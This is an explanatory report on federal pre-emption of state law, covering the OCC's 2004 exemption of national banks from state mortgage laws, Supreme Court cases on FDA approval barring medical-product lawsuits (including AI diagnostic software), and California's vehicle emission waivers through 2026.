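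To find out which happened, Di Maggio and colleagues split counties by national banks' share of lending before the rule. In the two-thirds of counties where that share was highest, national banks' competitors in states with lending laws increased their use of interest-only payments by 5 percentage points, adjustable rates by 6, and negative amortisation or balloon payments by 6, relative to competitors in states without such laws. Negative amortisation or balloon payments had appeared in only about 13% of such lenders' loans. There was no clear change in the remaining third of counties.

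Competitors took on risk in ways the law allowed, but their use of prepayment penalties did not measurably increase, as one would expect if state law still restricted them. This also makes it less likely that a general taste for risky lending in those counties produced the result. Counties with many national banks had smaller populations than others, but the findings held when the economists compared counties with similar incomes, unemployment and credit scores.

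The study provides fairly good evidence that competition changed the loans on offer, but weaker evidence that it made more of them fail. In counties where national banks were strong, competitors' interest-only and negative-amortisation loans became about 5 percentage points more likely to fall 90 days behind. The average for all competitors' loans there was roughly 27%. Stricter controls for local house prices and type of loan reduced the estimated increase to 3 points. Where national banks were weak, the estimate was 3.4 points, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 5.

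State law had not changed for these lenders, but their borrowers had less protection in practice, because the law had never required as much as lenders were providing before 2004. Exempting some firms can therefore weaken protection at firms that remain fully regulated, down to the legal minimum.

### Defaults on national banks' own loans

The second study, *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), tracked defaults among about 1.1 million subprime and other nonprime mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. The researchers, who were connected with the University of North Carolina, counted a loan as defaulting if it fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They adjusted for the borrower's credit score, debts and home equity, and for local house prices and unemployment.

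The researchers measured the odds of default, the number of loans that default for each one that does not. Their baseline was national banks' loans in states without lending laws. Before the OCC's rule, the odds for a fixed-rate refinance loan from a national bank in a state with a lending law were 0.65 times the baseline. For loans made in 2004, after the rule, they were 0.86 times the baseline, a rise of 32%. Over the same period, the odds for independent mortgage companies, still bound by state law, rose by 10%. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves a rise of about 20%, which the researchers attribute to the rule.

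| Type of loan | National banks, 2004 | Independent companies, 2004 | Net change, 2004 | Net change, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | +32% | +10% | +20% | +20% |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | +41% | +39% | +1% | 0% |
| Purchase, fixed rate | +7% | +5% | +2% | −10% |
| Purchase, adjustable rate | +11% | +44% | −23% | −31% |

The largest rise in defaults for national banks, 41%, was in adjustable-rate refinance loans made in 2004. Defaults on independent companies' loans of that type rose almost as much, so hardly any of the rise can be attributed to the OCC. The study's argument that pre-emption increased defaults rests on fixed-rate refinance loans, which made up 17% of the sample.

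That pattern partly fits the researchers' explanation. State laws restricted refinancing more tightly than home purchases (North Carolina's covered only refinancing), so an exemption should have mattered more for refinancing. But the figures for adjustable-rate purchase loans, the largest group, don't fit. If state law hardly affected those loans, the net change should be near zero, but it is −23% and −31%. Independent companies' loans must have worsened for some reason that the adjustments missed. A similar difference in the opposite direction could account for some of the 20%, and the study gives no margin of error for that figure.

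A 20% rise in the odds of default also amounts to only about 1.3 percentage points here. About 8.7% of national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans from 2005–06 defaulted in states with lending laws. Without the rise, the rate would have been roughly 7.4%.

The terms of the same loans did become riskier. Before the rule, 11% of national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans in states with lending laws had a prepayment penalty, a balloon payment, interest-only payments or negative amortisation. The share rose to 25% in 2004 and 29% in 2005–06. At independent companies it rose from 38% to 61%, a smaller proportional increase in the odds of a loan having one of these features. These comparisons do not adjust for differences between borrowers, but they agree with the other study's finding on prepayment penalties.

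The figures also support the OCC's argument that the banks it supervised were safer lenders than most of their subprime rivals. In every category and period, national banks' loans defaulted less often than those of independent companies. The OCC's conclusion that state law added nothing was weaker, because national banks changed their loans once the law no longer applied to them.

### How much of the crisis the rule can explain

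Legal writers disagree about how much the rule is to blame. *Foreclosing on the Federal Power Grab* (2013) names federal pre-emption as a cause of the mortgage collapse. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) cites Mason and colleagues, who treat blaming federal regulation for the subprime crisis as one of the critics' stock arguments. Columbia Law School's *National Banks Made Riskier Loans That Worsened Foreclosure Crisis, Study Shows* presented the North Carolina results as proof that the OCC's order directly increased foreclosures. This overstates the results, since three of the four loan types in the table show little or no net increase.

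The simplest objection to blaming the OCC is that national banks made too few subprime loans. Whalen analyses the federal housing department's 2002 list of 183 specialist subprime lenders, which included only five commercial banks. Those five made 27% of the loans by lenders on the list, and companies owned by banks made another 4%. Affiliates in the wider corporate groups, which the OCC's rule did not exempt, made 43%.

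In states where national banks had previously faced stricter laws, their share of subprime lending then rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group summarising an earlier North Carolina report. *2009 Report* (2016), a notice about that work, lists a Columbia Law School programme on state attorneys general as its funder. Ding and colleagues give a higher figure, 46% of high-cost loans in states with lending laws by 2007, but they include federally chartered savings institutions, which another regulator had exempted from state law in 1996. More than half of these loans still came from lenders that no federal regulator had exempted.

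Part of the growth came from companies changing category, as JP Morgan and HSBC switched to national charters in 2004 and national banks bought independent mortgage lenders. Buying a risky lender makes national banks' average loan riskier even if no company changes how it lends. If the exemption motivated the purchase or switch, the change is still an effect of the rule, but some of these deals would have happened anyway. To account for the two large switches, Di Maggio and colleagues treated both banks as national throughout.

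Falling house prices, careless investors and a general decline in lending standards also contributed to the crisis. Both studies allow for these causes by comparing lenders in the same states. Neither study estimates how many foreclosures the country would have avoided without the OCC's rule, and neither covers loans that banks kept on their own books. The North Carolina data also leave out loans that had been paid off or foreclosed on before December 2006. This omission matters most for the oldest loans.

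Some research found that stricter state laws also reduced subprime applications and lending. A family refused a loan it could have repaid is worse off, but default and foreclosure rates do not measure that harm.

### Dodd-Frank and the return of state law

The Supreme Court at first strengthened the OCC's position. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), it held that a national bank's mortgage subsidiary, like the bank itself, was exempt from state licensing and inspection. The OCC had also tried to reserve for itself the enforcement of state laws that still applied to national banks, but in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) the Court let state attorneys general sue the banks to enforce those laws.

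Congress went further in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Critics had complained, as Murphy reported in 2004, that the OCC had gone beyond the test in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), under which a state law falls if it would "prevent or significantly interfere with" a national bank's powers. Dodd-Frank made that test the rule for state consumer finance laws. Such a law also gives way if it discriminates against national banks or if another federal statute displaces it. The act added several limits on the OCC:

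- It must decide case by case, with substantial evidence for each finding, and review its decisions every five years.
- It may not claim the whole field of bank lending.
- A national bank's subsidiaries must obey state law, which reversed *Watters*.

National banks kept one large exemption, the right to charge customers anywhere the interest rates that their home state allows.

The act also raised the minimum federal protection for mortgage borrowers. All mortgage lenders must now make a reasonable, good-faith check that a borrower can repay. The act bans prepayment penalties on adjustable-rate mortgages and tightly limits them on others. Congress had the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau write the detailed rules, but a council of financial regulators can set the Bureau's rules aside. A repeat of the 2004 exemption would therefore leave mortgage borrowers with much more federal protection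 than they had then.

The OCC changed its rules less than the statute might suggest. In 2011 it deleted the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept the list of state laws that national banks could ignore. The Supreme Court took up the dispute again in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), which concerned a New York law requiring banks to pay at least 2% interest on escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for taxes and insurance. A lower court had ruled for the bank because the law tried to control a federal banking power, without considering how much the law interfered with that power. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and told judges to compare a state law's practical interference with the interference in the Court's earlier cases.

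In December 2025 the OCC proposed to declare that federal law overrides New York's escrow law and similar laws in 11 other states. It also proposed a rule confirming that banks may decide for themselves whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. Under Dodd-Frank, a court reviewing such a declaration weighs how well the OCC reasoned and does not have to defer to its conclusion.

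## Federal approval of medical products as a bar to state lawsuits

Unlike the state lending statutes that national banks escaped in 2004, much of the state law on medical products has no list of forbidden terms. Judges and juries develop it case by case, deciding after an injury whether the manufacturer should have designed the product differently or warned about a danger. The FDA makes its decision earlier, when it allows the product onto the market. In five cases between 1996 and 2013, the Supreme Court considered whether the FDA's decision prevents an injured patient from suing.

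### How a lawsuit regulates a product

A damages award can make an unsafe design expensive to keep, even though it doesn't order the company to change it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catheter injures ten patients a year and each wins $500,000. A redesign that costs $2 million a year and prevents the injuries would save the company $5 million a year in damages. If the patients can't sue, the redesign saves nothing in damages, though the company may still act out of concern for its reputation or about the FDA. Awards in a few states can also raise the effective standard nationwide.

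Lawsuits compensate the injured and give their lawyers access to a company's internal documents. Their great weakness is that nobody can sue until somebody is hurt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* recounts the history of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in 1970. Doctors linked it to serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of lawsuits followed. Many people concluded that lawsuits could not manage the risks of dangerous devices. Defenders of lawsuits argue instead that litigation exposed the defect and paid the women it had harmed.

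In 1970, California passed a law requiring approval of medical devices before sale. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA the job of approving devices nationally and barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court later had to decide whether a jury's verdict counts as a state requirement, and whether the FDA had imposed any federal requirement that the verdict could conflict with.

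| Case | Product | How it reached the market | Could the patient sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | Pacemaker | Similarity to an older device | Yes |
| *Riegel* (2008) | Heart catheter | Full FDA approval | No, unless the maker broke federal rules |
| *Levine* (2009) | Brand-name anti-nausea drug | Full FDA approval | Yes |
| *Mensing* (2011) | Generic digestive drug | Copy of an approved drug | No, over the warning |
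| *Bartlett* (2013) | Generic painkiller | Copy of an approved drug | No, over a design claim that turned on the warning |

### Two routes for medical devices

The FDA sorts devices by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only register their factories. Most Class II devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally require premarket approval, for which the company must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

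Premarket approval is much more thorough than 510(k) review. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr*, and about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Goodlin v. Medtronic, Inc* (1999). In a 510(k) review, the FDA considered only whether the new device matched an older one, even if the older one was unsafe.

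Lora Lohr's pacemaker was a Class III device, but the FDA had cleared it through the 510(k) process under an exception in the 1976 act. When it failed, she sued Medtronic in Florida for negligence and under strict liability, which makes a company pay for a defective product even if it took care. The Supreme Court let her suit continue because the FDA had found the pacemaker equivalent to earlier ones and had set no specific safety requirement for it that a Florida verdict could contradict.

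Charles Riegel's catheter, also made by Medtronic, burst inside him during a procedure to open an artery. The catheter had premarket approval, which decided the case. The Court held by eight votes to one that approval imposes federal requirements on the particular device, and that a jury would add to them by finding the design defective. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists the claims barred as a result, including negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling. A patient may still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved version.

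Two patients with equally defective implants can therefore have different rights because the manufacturers took different routes to market. The distinction has some logic, since FDA approval acts as ceiling pre-emption only when the agency has reviewed the device closely, and state law otherwise stays in force. But patients with the most dangerous kind of device, one that stays in the body or keeps the heart beating, are the most likely to lose the right to sue.

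### Brand-name and generic drugs

Prescription drugs go through a review at least as demanding as premarket approval for devices, but Congress never wrote a pre-emption clause for them like the one in the device law. Drug companies have had to rely on conflict pre-emption, arguing that they could not obey both the FDA and the state court.

Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and it entered an artery. A Vermont jury decided that an adequate warning about that method of injection would have prevented the injury. Wyeth answered that the FDA had approved its label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the approved label as a minimum and upheld the verdict, because an FDA regulation let Wyeth strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval.

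The FDA had taken Wyeth's side. In 2006 it declared in the preamble to a labelling rule that its approval displaced lawsuits like Levine's. The Court gave that declaration no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without first inviting comment. Justice Breyer stressed in a separate opinion that the Court had not considered a specific FDA regulation with the force of law. A future FDA might therefore be able to displace such lawsuits by issuing a formal rule.

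Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed tardive dyskinesia, an often permanent movement disorder, after taking metoclopramide for years. Their doctors had prescribed the brand-name version, Reglan, but pharmacists supplied generics. In a February 2009 letter quoted by the Fifth Circuit (2010) in Demahy's case, the FDA told manufacturers that patients should avoid taking the drug for more than 12 weeks in all but rare cases.

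Federal law requires a generic drug's label to match the brand's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) reasoned that state law required a stronger label, but federal rules kept the companies from writing one on their own. Both women therefore lost, by five votes to four. The majority conceded that the difference from *Levine* made little sense from the patients' point of view, since they could have sued the maker of brand-name Reglan if their pharmacists had given them that instead.

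Karen Bartlett tried to get around the problem by challenging the drug's design. Sulindac, a generic painkiller, had given her a severe skin reaction that left her disfigured and nearly blind. The label warned of severe skin reactions in general but named hers only in a list of possible side effects. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* notes that the FDA later recommended a specific warning for all drugs of that type. A jury awarded her $21 million for defective design.

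The manufacturer could not change the drug's composition or its label, so the lower court suggested that it could have obeyed both laws by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, again by five to four, according to Goodwin's *In Bartlett, Supreme Court Holds Plaintiff’s Design-Defect Claim Preempted* (2013). Two laws would almost never conflict if leaving the market counted as complying with both.

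The generic-drug cases leave a gap in responsibility for warning labels. In theory the brand-name company updates the label and generic makers copy it, but that company often stops selling the drug once generics arrive. Public Citizen, a consumer group, listed 434 generic drugs with no brand-name version left on the market. In testimony on generic labelling, its lawyer Zieve cited an industry estimate that 45% of generics sold, or about 2,000 products, had no brand-name version, though the 2,000 figure may count different versions of one drug separately. For these drugs, no company can both change the warning on its own and be held liable for failing to. The FDA can still order a change. In 2013 it proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, which would probably have allowed lawsuits against them again, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

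### Expert reviewers and juries

Every treatment harms some people. The best argument for pre-emption is that the FDA has to weigh those people against the ones the treatment helps, while a jury sees only the injured patient. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, one catheter prevents 200 deaths and causes 20, while a gentler design prevents 150 and causes 10. The first saves a net 180 lives and the second 140. But a jury shown one of the 20 deaths, and told that the other design would have halved them, could easily find the better catheter defective.

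PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies, argued in its brief in *Levine* that lawsuits push companies to add warnings without scientific support, which discourage doctors and patients from using the drug. Too many warnings on a label also make the serious dangers harder to find. The Heritage Foundation's *Killing Americans by Stifling Medical Innovation* opposed a 2009 bill to reverse *Riegel*, also arguing that 50 states would impose conflicting demands and that investors would avoid new devices. Congress did not pass the bill.

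This argument depends on the FDA having the relevant facts, and at the time of approval it often doesn't. A trial with 1,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one in 10,000. Breyer wrote in *Levine* that state lawsuits sometimes help the agency "uncover unknown drug hazards". Zieve cited an FDA study showing that critical safety changes to labels can come many years after approval. *Riegel* contains no exception for a hazard that emerges later, so a jury can't reconsider the design even when the jurors know much more than the FDA did.

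Even if the FDA was right that a device does more good than harm, the people it harms still have medical bills, and *Riegel* leaves them or their insurers to pay. Congress could pair the bar on lawsuits with a compensation fund, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986, but has not done so for devices.

State judges also limit liability on their own, which both sides' accounts of the courts leave out. Horvath (2026) argues in *Medical Device Dangers* that many of these judges apply a doctrine protecting unavoidably unsafe products too broadly to devices, which gives manufacturers less reason to investigate risks. Reversing *Riegel* would not restore the lawsuits that those state rulings block.

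### What happened when liability changed

*Riegel* protected devices with premarket approval but left 510(k) devices exposed, so researchers could compare the two. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that after the decision, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Doctors' treatment choices also changed, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. Companies clearly responded to their new protection, but counting approvals can't show whether the additional high-risk products caused more injuries or helped more very sick patients.

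Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, using federal mass lawsuits that combined some 215,000 individual cases. While a company was fighting such a lawsuit, which typically took about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to seek FDA clearance for a new product in the affected category. The decline among competitors in that category was about half as large. Launches recovered around the second year after the litigation ended, and the companies' other product lines showed no decline. So lawsuits delay new devices, but much less widely than the industry's warnings suggest.

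The devices that companies launched during and after litigation also appeared to be safer. They generated fewer reports of injury and death, and those outcomes made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device, so lower sales could explain some of the drop in the number of these reports. Patents offer a check that doesn't depend on sales, and a larger share of the patents that companies filed during litigation concerned safety.

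After *Riegel*, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk 510(k) devices. Galasso and Luo used that drop to confirm that litigation slows product launches. They did not test whether patients with the newly protected devices suffered more injuries, and a judgement on pre-emption needs that evidence.

In the 1990s the FDA moved many device types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Their makers no longer needed clearance, but they also lost a legal defence that relied on their compliance with FDA requirements. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared these device types with similar ones whose class had not changed. Reported hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison group. Deaths seem to have fallen too, though from an average of only 0.2 a year per device type. An earlier version of the study (Rogers,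 2023) also found fewer recalls.

Rogers attributes the improvement to the threat of lawsuits and offers two pieces of evidence. Large companies, which have more to lose in court than small ones that can go bankrupt, improved the most. And when the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, with no change in liability, safety did not measurably improve.

The second comparison comes closest to testing the effect of liability alone, but it compares different devices in different decades. The main analysis has another difficulty. It covers 56 device types that the FDA deregulated after 1996, and by then the Supreme Court had already allowed a lawsuit over a 510(k) device in *Lohr*. Rogers cites legal scholarship that many such devices still had substantial protection from lawsuits in the 1990s. But if lower courts had begun to follow *Lohr*, the makers had less protection to lose,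 and something else must explain part of the fall in injuries.

None of these studies isolates the effect of pre-emption on patients' safety. Together they give moderate support to the claim that liability makes devices safer, and so to the worry that *Riegel* removed a useful incentive for safety. They provide little evidence about drug labels, where the question is whether generic warnings became outdated after *Mensing*.

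### AI medical software

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and well over 90% of them had been cleared through 510(k). Many of these devices help radiologists read scans. Under *Lohr*, FDA clearance generally does not bar a patient from suing the maker of a program that missed their cancer.

Manufacturers argue that later legislation and FDA guidance turned 510(k) into a real safety review, which would bring it under *Riegel*. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, reported in 2018 that courts kept rejecting the argument based on legislation. Companies have a better argument where the FDA has written detailed requirements for one type of device, because *Lohr* left room for specific federal requirements to displace state ones. The FDA wrote such requirements in 2018 when it authorised the first AI system to detect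 diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. That system came through a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

Guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025 lets a company describe in advance how it will retrain or adjust its AI model. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes after clearance without a new application. This may weaken a defence based on *Mensing*, since a company with permission to correct its model can't easily argue that federal law stopped it from doing so.

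The FDA has also narrowed what it reviews. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on software that advises doctors to say it would not enforce device requirements against some programs that give a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance had treated such programs as devices. Without FDA approval, their makers have no *Riegel* defence, so state liability becomes the main check on them before and after sale.

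Rogers's results come from old and familiar products, so they support that exchange of review for liability less than they might seem to. He estimates that moving a device type from Class II to Class I makes it less safe unless it has been in use for at least about 63 years, and AI diagnostic software is far newer. The safety gains he found were also concentrated among large companies, whereas a start-up selling diagnostic software may have few assets for an injured patient to claim. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to inspect their products.

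The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program offers a more flexible review to promising products, some of which use AI. By August 2025 the agency had admitted almost 1,200 products and authorised at least 160. If one of them receives premarket approval, *Riegel* gives it the same protection as a device that went through the ordinary process, even if the FDA agreed to leave some questions about risk until after launch.

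Lawsuits may also catch fewer errors in software than in hardware. Riegel's catheter burst during the operation, but a patient whose scan was misread by software may never learn that a program was involved. Public records of device failures help lawyers find such cases. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database it didn't publish. Galasso and Luo found that only the published reports made a lawsuit more likely.

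## California's permission to set stricter vehicle emission rules

The Clean Air Act bars 49 states from setting emission standards for new cars and trucks, but lets California apply for an exemption. FDA approval, by contrast, protects the maker of a high-risk medical device from lawsuits in every state.

California's legislature ordered statewide vehicle standards in 1959, six years before any federal statute covered car emissions. Early drafts of Congress's 1967 legislation would have overridden vehicle emission law in all 50 states. California's members of Congress negotiated an exception, arguing that the state had unusually bad smog and that its experiments would serve as a "laboratory" for the whole country.

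### How a waiver works

The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) sets out the main provisions:

- Section 202(a) tells the EPA to set federal emission standards for new vehicles.
- Section 209(a) forbids states to adopt or enforce their own.
- Section 209(b) requires the EPA to waive that ban for any state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966. Only California had.
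- Section 177 lets other states copy California's standards.
- Section 209(e) creates a similar system for off-road engines, though no state may regulate new locomotives or the smaller engines in farm and construction machinery.

California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds that this determination was arbitrary, that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with section 202(a). The last test concerns whether manufacturers will have the technology and enough time to comply at a reasonable cost.

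Until 1977 each California standard had to be stricter than its federal counterpart. The standards are now judged together, so the state can accept a little more of one pollutant in exchange for less of another. The burden of proof is on opponents, who have to persuade the EPA that a ground for refusal exists. Since 1967 California has made more than 100 requests, counting amendments to earlier rules. The EPA refused one, in 2008, and withdrew one waiver, in 2019. Later administrations reversed both decisions.

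### Two standards and a national market

A state that copies California must adopt identical standards and give manufacturers two years' notice. It also needs an EPA-approved plan for meeting federal air-quality standards, but it doesn't need the EPA's permission to adopt the standards. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7% of new cars and light trucks and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles.

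Manufacturers face at most two sets of standards. A federal appeals court called the two resulting types of vehicle "federal cars" and "California cars", according to the State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A carmaker may build both, so a strict California rule doesn't automatically raise the standard that cars meet in other states.

Whether carmakers build all their cars to California's rules depends partly on cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollution control adds $30 to a car, that carmakers sell 10 million cars a year, and that keeping two versions in production costs them $200 million. If only California requires the control and buys 1 million of the cars, fitting it to the other 9 million would cost $270 million, so selling two versions is cheaper. If other states copy the rule and bring the total to 4 million, fitting the control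 to the remaining 6 million would cost $180 million, so selling one version everywhere is cheaper. Letting states copy California's rules thus gives California more influence over cars sold in states that never adopted them. That influence is much weaker for a requirement that adds thousands of dollars to each car.

California's rules can also spread through federal law. In 1989 the state adopted tighter exhaust standards for passenger cars. Congress, which was then rewriting the Clean Air Act, based the next federal standards on California's. The new federal standards took effect in stages from model year 1994 and cut the limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, from 1.0 to 0.4 grams per mile. In 1988 California had also required new cars to have equipment that monitors their emission controls, and Congress ordered the same for the whole country in 1990.

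### What the stricter rules achieved

*Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) examined half a century of American data and found that new vehicles' air pollution per mile had fallen by more than 99% since standards began. Several methods of analysis indicated that exhaust standards had caused most of the decline. This is good evidence that engine improvements would not have made cars as clean without regulation, but the study does not separate the effects of federal and Californian standards.

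California's contribution outside its borders depends mostly on how much sooner its example led Congress to require cleaner new cars. If Congress would otherwise have waited until 1999 to impose the requirements that began in 1994, the country gained five years of cleaner new cars. If the requirements would have begun in 1994 anyway, the example added nothing nationally, though Californians still benefited from an earlier start. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without California's example. Congress borrowed directly from the 1989 standards, so the example probably sped up the federal requirements, but the borrowing doesn't show by how much.

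*Association of Improved Air Quality with Lung Development in Children* (Gauderman et al., 2015) compared groups of children in five Southern California communities between 1994 and 2011. As the air became cleaner, the share with clinically low lung function at 15 fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Federal vehicle standards and controls on industry also tightened over those years, and fuels became cleaner, so only part of that gain can be credited to the waiver.

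A state's strict greenhouse gas rules can reduce emissions by less than the state estimates. Federal fuel-economy rules apply to the average of all the cars a company sells in the country. When some states force the company to sell more efficient cars, its national average improves, so it can sell more inefficient cars in other states and still comply. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012) simulated this in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* and found that more than half of the emissions savings from new cars in the strict states would be offset by higher emissions elsewhere. Companies can't offset savings this way under a limit that every car has to meet individually.

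### The case against one powerful state

Car buyers in Texas have no vote in California, but they pay for its stricter design if carmakers adopt it nationally, an objection a House committee raised in 1967. A requirement to sell electric cars can affect Texans even when manufacturers keep separate versions. A company that lacks willing buyers in California may discount electric cars there and try to recover the money by charging more for petrol cars in other states.

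The EPA made a broader version of this argument in June 2026. It said that California's waivers had "national effects", supplanted the EPA's authority, and conflicted with its aims of affordable vehicles and consumer choice. The argument is somewhat weaker because each state that copied California chose the stricter standards through its own government. But these states can choose only between California's standards and the federal ones, and can't write their own.

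Opponents also say that California's permission was originally meant to address smog. The state's mountains and weather trap smog from traffic over its cities, but a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a car emits it. The EPA relied on that difference in 2008 when it refused California's request to enforce its first greenhouse gas standards. The Obama administration granted the request the next year. California answers that the test under the act is whether the state needs its own vehicle programme as a whole, and that it still does. Tens of millions of its residents live or spend time in areas with some of the country's worst air.

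Fuel companies also lose sales when cars use less petrol. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that several energy companies could challenge the EPA's 2022 decision to restore a California waiver, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful.

### How Congress cancelled three waivers in 2025

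In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers it had granted under Joe Biden. The most important waiver allowed Advanced Clean Cars II, California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The other two covered a requirement to sell zero-emission trucks and a limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

The EPA sent them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress quickly cancel a federal agency's rule. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a resolution under this act needs only a simple majority, after at most ten hours of debate. Once the president signs it, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

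The act applies only to rules, and for decades the EPA had called its waivers orders. A rule sets requirements for the future, while an order settles a particular case, such as an application for a licence. The GAO concluded in March 2025 that the waivers were orders, and that even if they were rules, the act would not cover them because they concerned only California. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedures, agreed that the act did not apply. Senator Mike Lee had taken the same view in 2024, while sponsoring a bill to abolish the waiver provision.

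The House passed the three resolutions anyway. Senate leaders then changed the chamber's procedure so that anything an agency submits as a rule qualifies for the fast track, and the Senate passed the resolutions by narrow margins. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's regulations. Donald Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, about five months after the EPA published the waiver for Advanced Clean Cars II.

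California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the EPA had no power to relabel finished orders and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the rights of states. Lawyers who support the resolutions argue that Congress may cancel anything an agency submits. The Review Act also bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it. Another strong point for the federal side is that both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them, as the Constitution requires for any law. Congress could have ended the waivers by an ordinary statute. The difficulty for the states is persuading a court that a procedural flaw before the vote makes the resolutions invalid.

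### Where the disputes stand in late 2026

The law firm Pillsbury reported that after losing the three waivers, California used emergency regulations to restore its previous standards. Those standards depended on older waivers, and in June 2026 the EPA sent four more waivers to Congress, including those for the older car standards.

| Waiver granted | What it allows | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
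| 2009 | First greenhouse gas standards for cars | Sent to Congress in 2026; not repealed |
| 2013 | Advanced Clean Cars I: tighter pollution limits and more zero-emission cars | Sent to Congress in 2026; not repealed |
| 2022 | Restored parts of the 2013 waiver that the EPA had withdrawn in 2019 | Sent to Congress in 2026; not repealed |
| 2023 | Sales of zero-emission trucks | Cancelled in 2025; lawsuit pending |
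| January 2025 | Advanced Clean Cars II | Cancelled in 2025; lawsuit pending |
| January 2025 | Lower nitrogen oxides from heavy engines | Cancelled in 2025; lawsuit pending |
| January 2025 | Zero-emission mowers, leaf blowers and similar equipment | Sent to Congress in 2026; not repealed |

This time California sued before Congress voted. At an August hearing, Judge Beryl Howell worried that agencies could "willy-nilly decide" what counts as a rule, but also questioned whether she could hear the case (Guillén, 2026, *Judge mulls California challenge to Trump's air waiver rollback*). On September 2 she issued a preliminary injunction against the EPA. She wrote that the agency could not tell Congress the waivers were rules while ignoring the consequences of that change. She also told the EPA to restore the position that had existed before June (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort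 to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

The Senate never voted on the four waivers and has effectively run out of time to use the fast track. On November 4, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the injunction, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026). They argue that Howell interfered with Congress's control of its own procedure. The states' challenge to the 2025 resolutions was still pending then. The federal government is separately suing California's air regulator, arguing that a federal energy law displaces the state's greenhouse gas and electric-car standards whether or not California has a waiver.

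Federal standards have meanwhile fallen below California's. On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for regulating them. It also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from model year 2012 onward, effective April 20 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). Massachusetts, California and others have challenged the withdrawal of the finding. Their case was undecided on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Carmakers have asked the court not to reinstate the Biden-era standards, which they say would force them to take "drastic actions" such as restricting sales of petrol cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*).

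Federal limits on smog-forming pollutants still apply, but the EPA now sets no limits under the Clean Air Act on greenhouse gases from new vehicles. Section 209(a) of the Act still bars any state standard "relating to the control of emissions". Unless a court reads that ban more narrowly, a state can set its own greenhouse gas standards for new vehicles only under a California waiver that remains in force.

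### A higher standard that needs permission

California can enforce its stricter vehicle emission standards only while it has a federal waiver for them. This weakness was easy to overlook for decades because the EPA almost always granted the waivers. States that adopt California's standards may enforce them only if California holds a waiver, so cancelling one waiver can remove the stricter rule from more than a dozen states at once.

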